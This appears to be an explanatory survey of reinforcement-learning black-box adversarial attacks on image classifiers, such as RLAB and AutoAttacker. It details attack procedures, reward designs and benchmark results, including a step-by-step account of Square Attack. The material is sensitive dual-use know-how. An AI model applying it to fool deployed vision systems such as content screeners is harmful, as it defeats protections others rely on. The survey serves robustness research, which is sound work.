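# Black-box adversarial attacks trained with reinforcement learning: measuring and improving the robustness of image classifiers

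## Adversarial images, black-box access and reinforcement learning

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Small changes to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the classifier return a wrong label. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and a procedure for producing such pictures is an adversarial attack. Most attacks use the network's internal weights to work out how to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send pictures to the classifier and observe its outputs. Since 2019, a few research groups have trained black-box attacks with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent alters a picture, observes how the classifier's output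 changes, and over many attempts learns which alterations cause a wrong label.

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, give two uses for their system, RLAB. It can measure how robust a classifier is, and the images it produces can be added to the training data to make the classifier more robust. Both uses need checking. An attack's success rate depends on the quality of the attack as well as the fragility of the classifier, so it does not measure robustness by itself. Retraining may make the classifier resist small changes in general, or only the attack that produced the images.

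### What counts as an adversarial example

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A photograph from ImageNet, a larger standard collection with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 numbers at 224 by 224 pixels. Here x is the image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier and δ is the change that the attacker adds. The classifier returns a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score.

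*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. For an image x that the classifier assigns to class y, x + δ is an adversarial example if the highest-scoring class is no longer y, the size of δ is at most the perturbation budget ε, and every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1, so that it is a valid image.

Attackers pursue one of two goals, which Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, write out as optimization problems. The maximum-loss goal fixes the budget and makes the classifier as wrong as possible within it:

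maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The minimum-norm goal turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that flips the label:

minimize ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the top class of f(x + δ) differing from y

The first goal gives a yes-or-no result for each image, depending on whether the attack flipped the label within the budget. The second gives a distance for each image, which is more informative but harder to measure correctly, since finding a change of size 2 that flips the label does not rule out one of size 1.

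Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a gray image has four pixels. Shifting each of them by 0.03 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 0.06. Shifting only one pixel by 0.06 gives 0.06 on both measures. The two changes are equally large under L2, but only the first stays within an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

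On real images the gap is much wider. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, and a change that uses it fully on all 3,072 numbers has an L2 norm of about 1.74. Domico and colleagues allow their agent an L2 norm of 0.3, so success rates under the two budgets cannot be compared. Neither norm models human eyesight well. Both are convenient proxies, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, called the best measure of similarity an open question.

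An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which takes more queries. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested the same method both ways on ImageNet in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They needed an average of 1,665 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 7,899 for targeted ones.

### What the attacker can see

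A white-box attacker has the weights of the classifier under attack (the victim model) and can use them to compute how a slight increase in each pixel value would change the loss. These rates of change form the gradient. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses this gradient to change the image in many small steps, bringing the image back within the perturbation budget after each step.

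A black-box attacker can only make queries. A query is one image that the victim model evaluates, so a batch of eight images counts as eight queries. The number of queries is a natural measure of an attack because queries take time and cost money, and because a service can limit them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite a commercial image-screening service that charged more than $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, a million-query attack would cost about $2,400.

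The number of queries an attack needs depends on what the classifier returns. Score-based feedback gives the attacker the probability of every class, while label-only feedback gives only the top class, as in a photo app that tags pictures without showing any confidence. Ilyas and colleagues measured the difference with targeted attacks on Inception v3, a common ImageNet classifier, at an L-infinity budget of 0.05. With all the probabilities, 99.2% of attacks succeeded and the median was 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, tested on a smaller sample of 100 images, the success rate was 90% and the median was 2.7 million queries.

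Probabilities shift slightly with every small change to the image, so an attacker who can see them learns immediately whether a change helped, even when the label stays the same. The agents of Sarkar and colleagues and of Domico and colleagues both compute their rewards from probabilities, so neither would work in its present form against a service that returned only labels.

### Three older ways of working without gradients

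*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) sorts the non-learning attacks by how they make up for the missing gradient. Some estimate it, some search at random, and others use another model's gradient.

The most direct approach is to estimate the gradient. The attacker queries the model with one pixel value raised slightly, then with it lowered slightly, and uses the difference between the two scores to estimate the slope for that value. ZOO, the attack of Chen and colleagues, works this way. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. ZOO avoids most of these queries by updating a small batch of pixel values at a time and trying the important ones first.

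The NES attack (for natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas and colleagues introduced, nudges all the pixels at once. It draws a random noise pattern u, queries the image with a little of u added and again with the same amount subtracted, and weights the pattern by the difference in the class probability P. Averaging over n patterns gives the estimate

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

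where σ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate is crude, but crude is good enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, took a single gradient step on ImageNet pictures with the correct sign on a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs on the rest, and the classifier still mislabeled more than 60% of them. Their own attack, Bandits, saves further queries by exploiting two regularities. The gradient at one step closely resembles the gradient at the next (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction), so the attack carries its last estimate forward. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so it can estimate whole tiles instead of single pixels.

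Random search does not use gradients. SimBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, takes under 20 lines of code. It picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as single pixel values or smooth wave patterns across the image, and adds a small step in that direction. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. Because the directions are perpendicular and SimBA never uses one twice, T steps of length ε change the image by an L2 norm of at most √T · ε. For example, 400 steps of length 0.2 give a norm of at most 4. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out the drawback that a later step cannot undo a poor earlier one.

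Transfer attacks work because an adversarial example made against one model often fools another. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, queried a hosted classifier for labels, trained a substitute network on them, attacked the substitute with white-box methods and sent the resulting images to the hosted classifier, which mislabeled 84.24% of them. Unlike the other attacks, this one uses its queries to build the substitute, and attacking each new image afterwards takes almost no further queries. An agent that trains first and attacks later also makes most of its queries up front, which raises the same question of whether to count the training queries.

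### Square Attack, the usual yardstick

Most papers on attack agents compare themselves with Square Attack, a random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2019. Krone and colleagues still treated it as the method to beat in September 2026. Its L-infinity version goes like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift every color channel by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random. Query the victim model, and stop if the label is already wrong.
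2. Choose the side length of a square. At first the square covers 5% of the image, which on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels means a side of 50.
3. Place the square at a random position and pick a random sign for each color channel. Inside the square, reset the change to +ε or −ε accordingly, and clip any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the result and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. If the margin has shrunk, keep the square. If not, discard it.
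5. Go back to step 2 until the margin turns negative, which means the label has flipped, or until the queries run out. With a limit of 10,000, the area of the square halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds, by which time the side is down to about 3 pixels.

The attack involves no learning, yet it works remarkably well, partly because it keeps nearly every pixel at the limit of the allowed change throughout. The square shape also helps. Convolutional networks, the dominant kind of image classifier when the attack appeared, scan a picture with small square filters, and a square patch of constant color fully disturbs more of those filters than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with scattered pixels. The initial stripes help too,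 since starting from random noise instead raised the median from 11 queries to 26. On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures on which the attack succeeded.

The L2 version must work differently because L2 limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels. It picks two windows, erases the change in one and uses the room this leaves under the limit for a larger change in the other.

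Square Attack does not reuse information about the victim model from one image to the next. It also accepts a square only if the margin improves immediately. Reinforcement learning could in principle improve on both points.

### Reinforcement learning for newcomers

Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such transition. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives a numerical reward. A run from a starting state to a stopping point is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. In an attack, the victim model is part of the environment, and the reward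 typically reflects how much the agent has lowered the victim's confidence in the correct label.

The agent does not try to maximize the next reward alone. It maximizes the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come in the episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Sarkar and colleagues use 0.95, and Domico and colleagues use 0.99. A reward twenty steps away keeps 36% of its weight at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99.

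A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. The Q-function estimates the return from taking a given action in that state and then following the policy. These estimates allow an agent to accept a step that gains nothing now but makes a large gain possible later, which Square Attack cannot do. Whether such steps improve attacks on images is an empirical question, and some attack agents are designed to consider only immediate rewards.

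Three learning algorithms recur in this literature.

- **Deep Q-learning** trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function and then takes whichever action has the highest estimate. It suits problems with a short list of separate actions, and Sarkar and colleagues use a variant of it.
- **Proximal policy optimization**, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than the value function predicted. Its distinguishing feature, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) sets out, is a clipped objective that removes any incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update, which keeps training stable.
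- **Soft actor-critic**, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trains a policy (the actor) against a learned estimate of the return (the critic), and rewards the actor for behaving as randomly as it can while still succeeding. It can learn repeatedly from stored past experience, an obvious attraction when every new piece of experience costs a query.

### Success rates, query counts and a trap

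Researchers summarize most attacks with two numbers. The first is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that are misclassified within the perturbation budget and the query limit. Researchers normally attack only images that the victim model classified correctly, since otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count as successes. The second is the average number of queries per image. Nearly everyone computes this average over successful attacks only, which can be badly misleading.

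In a hypothetical example, two attacks target the same 100 images, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Sixty of the images are easy to attack and forty are hard.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy images | fools all, 100 queries each | fools all, 80 queries each |
| 40 hard images | fools none | fools 35, 600 queries each |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 95% |
| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 272 |
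| Average queries, all images | 460 | 308 |

Attack B needs fewer queries than A on every image that A can solve, and it solves 35 more. Yet its average query count is almost three times A's under the usual convention, which includes B's successes on the hard images but excludes A's failures. Lowering the query limit can also make an attack look more efficient by excluding hard images from the average. With a limit of 500, B fails on all 35 hard images, and its average falls from 272 queries to 80.

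Average query counts can mislead when attacks succeed on different sets of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Inception v3 under an L2 budget of 5 and found that the wave-pattern version of SimBA averaged 651 queries, against 1,100 for Square Attack. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, the ranking reversed, with SimBA averaging 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar reversal with a simplified version of Bandits under an L-infinity budget. It averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than the 1,735 of NES, but only 1,214 on the images where NES succeeded.

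Guo and colleagues warned in 2019 that an attack can artificially lower its query count by succeeding less often or by making larger changes to the images. Comparing attacks only on images where they all succeed removes most of this problem. So does plotting the success rate at every query limit, as Krone and colleagues do for some of their tests. The main average query counts reported by the Sarkar, Domico and Krone groups all exclude failed attacks. The query limits also differ, with Sarkar's group allowing 3,500 queries and Krone's allowing 10,000.

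## Turning an attack into a reinforcement learning problem

To train an attack agent, a researcher has to define what the agent observes, what it may do and what earns it a reward. Domico and colleagues set out the correspondence most plainly:

| Reinforcement learning | Attack on a classifier |
|---|---|
| State | the image as it now stands, its correct label, and the class probabilities the victim model returns for it |
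| Action | a small change to some or all of the pixel values |
| Transition | the victim model evaluates the altered image, which costs one query |
| Reward | how far the output has moved toward a wrong label |
| Episode | all the steps on one image, until the label flips or the steps run out |

A Markov decision process requires the state to contain everything that affects what happens next. The state in the table falls slightly short because it omits the original image, so the agent cannot directly observe how much of the perturbation budget it has used. *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) fills this gap by including the L2 distance at each of the last four steps in the state of its RLAB agent.

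### A three-step episode

Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the victim model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90. The agent makes three changes, after which "cat" stands at 0.40 and "dog" at 0.45, so the label has flipped. Domico and colleagues reward each step by the drop in the logarithm of the correct class's probability:

| Step | Probability of "cat" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 → 0.80 | ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118 |
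| 2 | 0.80 → 0.55 | ln(0.80/0.55) = 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.55 → 0.40 | ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.318 |
| Total | 0.90 → 0.40 | ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.811 |

The middle values cancel, so the total depends only on where the episode starts and ends. An agent that takes 300 steps to get from 0.90 to 0.40 also earns 0.811, even if the probability climbs to 0.95 on the way. With this reward alone, the agent has no incentive to use fewer queries.

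Discounting is one such ingredient. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three-step episode returns 0.801, while an episode that covers the same distance in thirty equal steps returns 0.704. With a factor of 0.9, the gap is much wider, with returns of 0.713 and 0.259. The other common ingredient is a fixed penalty per step. In *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks*, Kulkarni (2018) subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for every change to the image. In the example, the same penalty would reduce the return to 0.511 after three steps and −2.189 after thirty.

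Kulkarni also added 10 to the reward for flipping the label and subtracted 1 for failing to do so within 15 steps. A success bonus like this helps because the log-probability reward ignores whether the label has flipped. With ten classes, the correct one can stay on top with a probability of just 0.11 if the other nine share the rest evenly. Lowering its probability from 0.90 to 0.11 would give a reward of 2.10, far more than the successful attack above. Such an even split is unlikely in practice, but the reward does not rule it out. Krone and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding the log probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class, which turns positive exactly when the label flips.

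Rewards built from differences go back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which assigned each state a number, its potential, and used changes in potential as extra rewards to guide an agent toward a goal. The extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, s the old state and s′ the new one. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the discounted total of these extra rewards is the same for every finished episode, so they cannot change which policy is best. Domico and colleagues leave out the γ and use the difference as the only reward, so their discounted return favors early drops in probability.

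If the reward counts drops in the probability but ignores rises, an agent can move the probability back and forth between 0.80 and 0.55, collecting 0.375 on every drop without ever fooling the classifier. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind on agents navigating small grid worlds. None of the agents learned the task in 20 training runs.

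Domico and colleagues also never penalize a rise in the probability, but they discard any change that fails to lower it, which prevents the loop. The image then stays the same and the reward is zero. Like Square Attack, their agent therefore cannot keep a change that raises the probability now but would help later. It can still learn which changes to try first.

### What the designer has to choose

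The number of pixels an action can change affects both the number of queries and the difficulty of learning. Domico and colleagues let each action alter five of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, by at most 0.05 each. An agent would need at least 615 such actions to change every number once. That matters little under their L2 budget of 0.3, which about eight full-strength actions on different numbers use up, but it would be a serious handicap under an L-infinity budget that allows every number to change. The agent in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (2025) also changes only a limited number of scattered pixels.

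Kulkarni divided the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and let the agent pick one block at a time. On CIFAR-10 this gives 256 possible actions, few enough for deep Q-learning to compare them all. With changes of 0.1 per pixel value, the trained agent fooled the classifier on 43.9% of unseen images, compared with 10.9% for a policy that picked blocks at random. The random policy is a useful control because it shows how often the perturbations succeed without any learning.

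At the other extreme, Krone and colleagues change the whole image in one action. The agent can then test a complete perturbation with a single query, but it has to learn thousands of output values at once.

The designer can limit distortion with a fixed rule or through the reward. A fixed rule shrinks any change that exceeds the distortion budget. The reward method allows changes of any size but reduces the agent's reward as distortion grows. Domico and colleagues built both versions. Over training, average success rates rose by 8.7% to 13.2% with the rule, depending on the victim model, and by 5.1% to 9.7% with the reward. The reward version also controlled distortion poorly, with average L2 norms between 0.11 and 0.42 across datasets and victim models.

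The weight on distortion may explain part of this. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.01, so a final distance of 0.3 would subtract only 0.003 from the 0.811 in the example. (This follows their acceptance rule. Their printed reward formula attaches the weight to the probability term instead.)

*Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) relies entirely on the reward, and its agent, DBAR, needs only the predicted label. A perturbation η receives a reward of 1/‖η‖ if it flips the label and −1/‖η‖ if it fails, using the L-infinity norm. A successful perturbation of size 0.04 receives 25 and one of size 0.02 receives 50, while a failure is penalized less if the perturbation was large. This reward encourages the agent to enlarge its perturbations until they work and then shrink them. But when Huang and colleagues trained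 one agent on many images, its success rate fell during training because it could raise its reward by making smaller perturbations that failed more often.

The same experiments are relevant to whether an agent should keep what it learns from one image to the next. Trained on each image separately, with up to 20,000 queries, DBAR fooled a ResNet-20 on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested within an L-infinity budget of 0.04. A single agent trained across images fooled the same kind of network only about 50% of the time, but it needed no further queries after training. The perturbations in the two cases may not have been the same size. Domico and colleagues also train across images, whereas Krone and colleagues start a new agent for every image, so they have no shared training phase whose queries could be spread over later attacks.

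### AutoAttacker

Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen (June 2019) called *AutoAttacker* the first framework of its kind, although Kulkarni had posted his agent seven months earlier. They objected that attacks such as Bandits discard what they learn about the victim model with each new image. AutoAttacker instead trains one agent across all the images.

The victim model is a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. The state consists of 300 numbers, which encode features of the image, the target class and the victim model's output. The action is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, which the program adds to the image.

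Deep Q-learning cannot handle such an action, since even with only three settings per pixel it would have 3⁷⁸⁴ actions to compare, a number with 375 digits. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, had developed for tasks such as moving a simulated robot arm. Like soft actor-critic, DDPG trains an actor and a critic, but its actor turns each state into one definite action. In AutoAttacker, each step goes as follows:

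1. The actor proposes a change to the image, and the program adds random noise to it so that the agent explores.
2. The program queries the victim model, computes the reward, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer and trains the critic to predict r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor, which keep the critic's target from shifting too quickly.
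4. It adjusts the actor toward actions that the critic rates more highly.
5. It moves both copies a tenth of the way toward the current networks.

The fourth step lets the attack work without the victim's gradient. The program has access to the critic's weights, so it can compute how changing each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. The actor follows the critic's gradient, which is useful only to the extent that the critic has learned how the victim model behaves.

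For targeted attacks, the exploration noise has a shape. The program takes a random image x_T of the target digit, subtracts the original image x_O, multiplies the difference by random numbers between 0 and 1, and divides by the step number t:

noise = U(0,1) · (x_T − x_O) / t

In a targeted attack, such as turning a 3 into a 4, the noise itself pushes the image toward a real 4, most strongly at the first step. Untargeted attacks used plain uniform noise. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do not report how often the shaped noise succeeds without a trained actor, so its share of the targeted successes is unknown.

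They tried several combinations of six reward terms and found that this one worked most reliably:

R = w₁F_T + w₄ · max(0, F_T − F_other) + c / (w₅‖a‖)

F_T is the target class's score after the step, F_other is the highest score among the other classes, ‖a‖ is the L2 size of the action, and c and the w's are constants. The first term rewards a high target score, the second adds a bonus once the target class has the highest score, and the third gives a larger reward for smaller actions.

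This reward gives the agent the current score at every step, whereas the log-probability reward depends only on the change. If the scores are probabilities, no term is negative, so a longer episode can earn more than a shorter one. An agent that keeps the target class just below the highest score continues to collect rewards, whereas success ends the episode. Only the bonus in the second term and the discount factor of 0.9 discourage the agent from delaying success.

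Each episode ended when the attack succeeded or after 100 steps. In the targeted tests, the agent had to turn every digit into the next one, such as a 1 into a 2. The table compares the results with GenAttack (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), a method with no learned policy. GenAttack maintains six altered copies of an image, keeps the best one, and replaces the others by mixing pixel values from pairs of copies and adding random changes.

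| Attack on MNIST | L-infinity budget | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker, targeted | 0.3 | 6% | 19 (mean) |
| AutoAttacker, targeted | 0.4 | 44% | 11 (mean) |
| AutoAttacker, untargeted | 0.4 | 73.4% | 55 (mean) |
| GenAttack, targeted | 0.3 | 100% | 996 (median) |

AutoAttacker's low query counts include only successful attacks. If every failed episode ran for the full 100 steps, the targeted attack at 0.3 used about 95 queries per image, or nearly 1,600 for each success. Its 6% success rate is poor, but the table doesn't show which method would do better with equal queries. GenAttack had a limit of 100,000 queries, a thousand times higher, and attacked a different MNIST model with randomly chosen targets.

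Tsingenopoulos and colleagues called their results preliminary. They explained that because the agent trains after every query, it can settle too early on a narrow set of actions. Similar actions produce similar outputs from the victim model, so the critic has little to learn from and the actor keeps proposing similar actions. The size of the action makes this worse, since AutoAttacker's has 784 values and continuous-control tasks rarely involve more than about 20. The agent could also get stuck on an image where no further step helped, so they suggested restarting the episode when the reward stopped improving.

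Training was also unstable at higher discount factors, where the critic's estimates could grow out of control. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues traced this to the discount factor's interaction with the action-size term. This is plausible because c / (w₅‖a‖) grows without limit as the action shrinks toward zero, and a higher discount factor adds up more of these terms.

They also claimed that AutoAttacker needs no differentiable victim model, that it is robust to defenses such as obfuscated gradients and adversarial training, and that it can still work when the model returns only a yes or no. The first claim is true because the agent uses only the model's outputs, but it is equally true of SimBA, Square Attack and GenAttack. Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on CIFAR-10 against a defense that rounds pixel values coarsely and so has no usable gradient, and reached 93% targeted success.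 That result does not show that such attacks can beat adversarial training, which changes how the classifier responds to altered images and does not depend on hiding the gradient. AutoAttacker's only reported tests were on an undefended network that returned class probabilities. Three years later, Huang and colleagues gave the first good evidence that an agent can learn from labels alone.

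## RLAB, an agent that adds and removes distortion patch by patch

AutoAttacker's agent had to choose 784 pixel changes at once, and it struggled to learn. In RLAB, which a group at Hewlett Packard Enterprise has developed since 2022, the agent chooses only how many small patches of the image to distort and how many to restore. A fixed procedure selects the patches.

The design first appeared in a 2022 workshop paper, *Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning*. The 2023 versions used only Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. By 2024 Sarkar and colleagues had added other distortions, and in 2025 they also reported results for targeted attacks.

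### One step of the attack

On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, RLAB normally uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels. That makes a grid of 112 by 112, or 12,544 patches. Each step then goes as follows:

1. **Test the patches.** The program measures how much the probability of the correct class changes when it adds a small, fixed amount of distortion to a patch. It does this for every patch. It also measures the effect of restoring patches that it distorted earlier.
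2. **Rank them.** One list starts with the patches where new distortion has the most effect. Another starts with the distorted patches whose restoration would have the least.
3. **Choose two numbers.** The agent sees both lists, the class probabilities and the L2 distances of the last four steps. It picks how many patches to distort, from one to eight, and a smaller number to restore.
4. **Change the image.** The program distorts and restores that many patches from the top of the two lists.
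5. **Check the label.** The victim model evaluates the new image and the agent receives its reward. The loop ends when the label is wrong or after 3,500 steps.

Once the attack has changed the classifier's label, a clean-up stage reduces the distortion. In the version Sarkar and colleagues described in 2023, this stage repeatedly restores the patch that reduces the L2 distance most for the least loss of progress, as long as the label stays wrong.

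The agent chooses from at most 36 pairs of numbers. In 2023, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues let it choose only a single number N between 1 and 8 (*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*). At each step, the program distorted N + 1 patches and restored N.

A dueling deep Q-network makes the choice. An ordinary deep Q-network estimates the return of each action separately. The dueling version splits its last layer into two parts, one estimating the value V of the current state and the other the advantage A of each action, and combines them:

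Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

Suppose an image is easy to attack, so any action will earn a return of about 50. The network can learn the 50 from every action it tries, and then needs to learn only the small differences between actions, such as +2 for distorting five patches and −1 for distorting eight. This suits RLAB because the ranking has already selected the promising patches, and the exact number distorted may often matter little.

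Sarkar and colleagues isolated the contribution of learning by replacing the agent, on ResNet-50, with fixed numbers of patches that they had tuned in advance. The fixed rule needed an average of 210 queries and reached an average L2 distance of 5.62, while the trained agent needed 169 and reached 4.03. Learning therefore reduced the queries by about 20% and the distance by about 28%. That is a useful gain, but even the fixed rule would beat the 401 queries that the same paper lists for Square Attack. Most of RLAB's apparent advantage comes from testing and ranking the patches, which involves no reinforcement learning.

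### Undoing moves instead of looking ahead

Sarkar and colleagues justify the restoring action by comparing the attack to a board game. A player cannot take back a bad move, so game programs search possible continuations before choosing a move. With N options per move, looking d moves ahead means considering about N^d sequences. With 12,544 patches, there are about 157 million sequences of two moves and 2 trillion of three.

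An attack on an image can undo earlier moves. If noise in one corner seemed useful at step 10 but contributes nothing by step 40, the program can restore that corner and distort another patch instead. Sarkar and colleagues say that this is equivalent to replaying all the moves in one step and reduces the complexity from O(N^d) to O(N), where N is the computation needed to evaluate one level of the tree and grows with image size.

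Undoing distortions repairs mistakes, but RLAB can still miss combinations of patches that a tree search would find. Suppose that distorting patch A or patch B alone has no effect, but distorting both lowers the correct class's probability by 0.3. A search two moves deep would find the pair. RLAB tests patches one at a time, so it would rank both near the bottom of its list. Two top-ranked patches may also disturb the same feature, in which case distorting both may achieve little more than distorting one.

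RLAB is better described as a greedy search that can remove distortion it added earlier. It is unclear how much this removal helps, because Sarkar and colleagues compare the agent with a fixed rule that also restores patches, not with an agent that only adds distortion.

### The probability-dilution reward

The reward uses a quantity that Sarkar and colleagues call probability dilution, or PD. It rises as probability moves from the correct class to its rivals:

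PD = −1 / ln(1/p_correct) + 1 / ln(1/p_rival 1) + … + 1 / ln(1/p_rival n)

The number of rivals, n, is a setting. The reward for a step is the gain in dilution divided by the L2 distance that the step added:

reward = (PD after − PD before) / (L2 after − L2 before)

For example, a step might lower the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.60 and raise that of one rival class from 0.08 to 0.35.

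| | Correct class | Rival | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.08 | −9.49 + 0.40 = −9.10 |
| After | 0.60 | 0.35 | −1.96 + 0.95 = −1.01 |

The gain is 8.09, so the reward is about 40 if the step added 0.2 to the L2 distance and about 20 if it added 0.4. This gives the agent an incentive to make small changes, which the plain log-probability reward does not.

The formula gives the largest rewards at the start of an attack, because 1/ln(1/p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. Lowering the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90 while the rival rises from 0.008 to 0.08 earns about 90. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.40 while the rival rises from 0.35 to 0.55 earns only 1.6, even though this flips the label. The log-probability reward of Domico and colleagues is larger for the second drop, giving 0.41 for 0.60 to 0.40 and 0.10 for 0.99 to 0.90.

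Dilution turns positive exactly when the predicted label changes if there is only one rival class, but it can turn positive earlier if there are several. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each, dilution is already 0.57 although the classifier still predicts the correct class.

Dividing by the added distance can also penalize a good step. Restoring a patch removes all the noise that has built up there, so a step can leave the image closer to the original. If dilution rises by 2 while the distance falls by 0.1, both have improved, but the reward is −20. Sarkar and colleagues mention that restoring noisy patches reduces the added distance, but they describe no safeguard for this case.

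The printed formulas also contain sign problems. In 2023, Sarkar and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the whole reward, which would punish successful steps if dilution means what they say it does in the text. In the 2025 formula for targeted attacks, the minus sign is on the target class, although the stated aim is to raise that class's probability. These are probably misprints, but anyone rebuilding the agent from the papers would have to correct them.

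### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of the validation images to train the agent and the rest to evaluate it. Their main test attacks a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows their figures for RLAB and some competing attacks. LeBA and CG-Attack combine queries with information from substitute models.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average queries | L2 distance, as listed | Success rate |
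|---|---|---|---|
| RLAB, Gaussian noise | 178 | 4.74 maximum, 2.48 average | 100% |
| LeBA | 178.7 | 16.37 | 99.9% |
| CG-Attack | 210 | not listed | 97.3% |
| Square Attack | 401 | 5 | 99.8% |
| SimBA | 1,665 | 5 maximum, 3.98 average | 98.6% |

The workshop version reported 169 queries at an average distance of 4.01. It also covered two more networks. On Inception v3, Sarkar and colleagues reported 132 queries for RLAB, 139 for CG-Attack and 351.9 for Square Attack. On VGG-16, CG-Attack needed fewer queries than RLAB (77 against 98), but it succeeded on 99.4% of the images, while RLAB succeeded on all of them.

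According to that paper's abstract, RLAB is 42%, 32% and 31% ahead of Square Attack on ResNet-50, Inception v3 and VGG-16, respectively. Only the VGG-16 figure matches the reduction in queries in the tables. On ResNet-50, RLAB used 42% as many queries as Square Attack, a reduction of 58%. On Inception v3, it used 38% as many, a reduction of 62%, and the abstract's 32% matches neither figure.

On CIFAR-10, RLAB fooled a ResNet-50 on every image with an average of 60 queries. CG-Attack averaged 81.6, EigenBA (another attack from 2022) 99, and SimBA 353. RLAB's average L2 distance was 1.3, more than four times the budget of 0.3 that Domico and colleagues allow on the same dataset.

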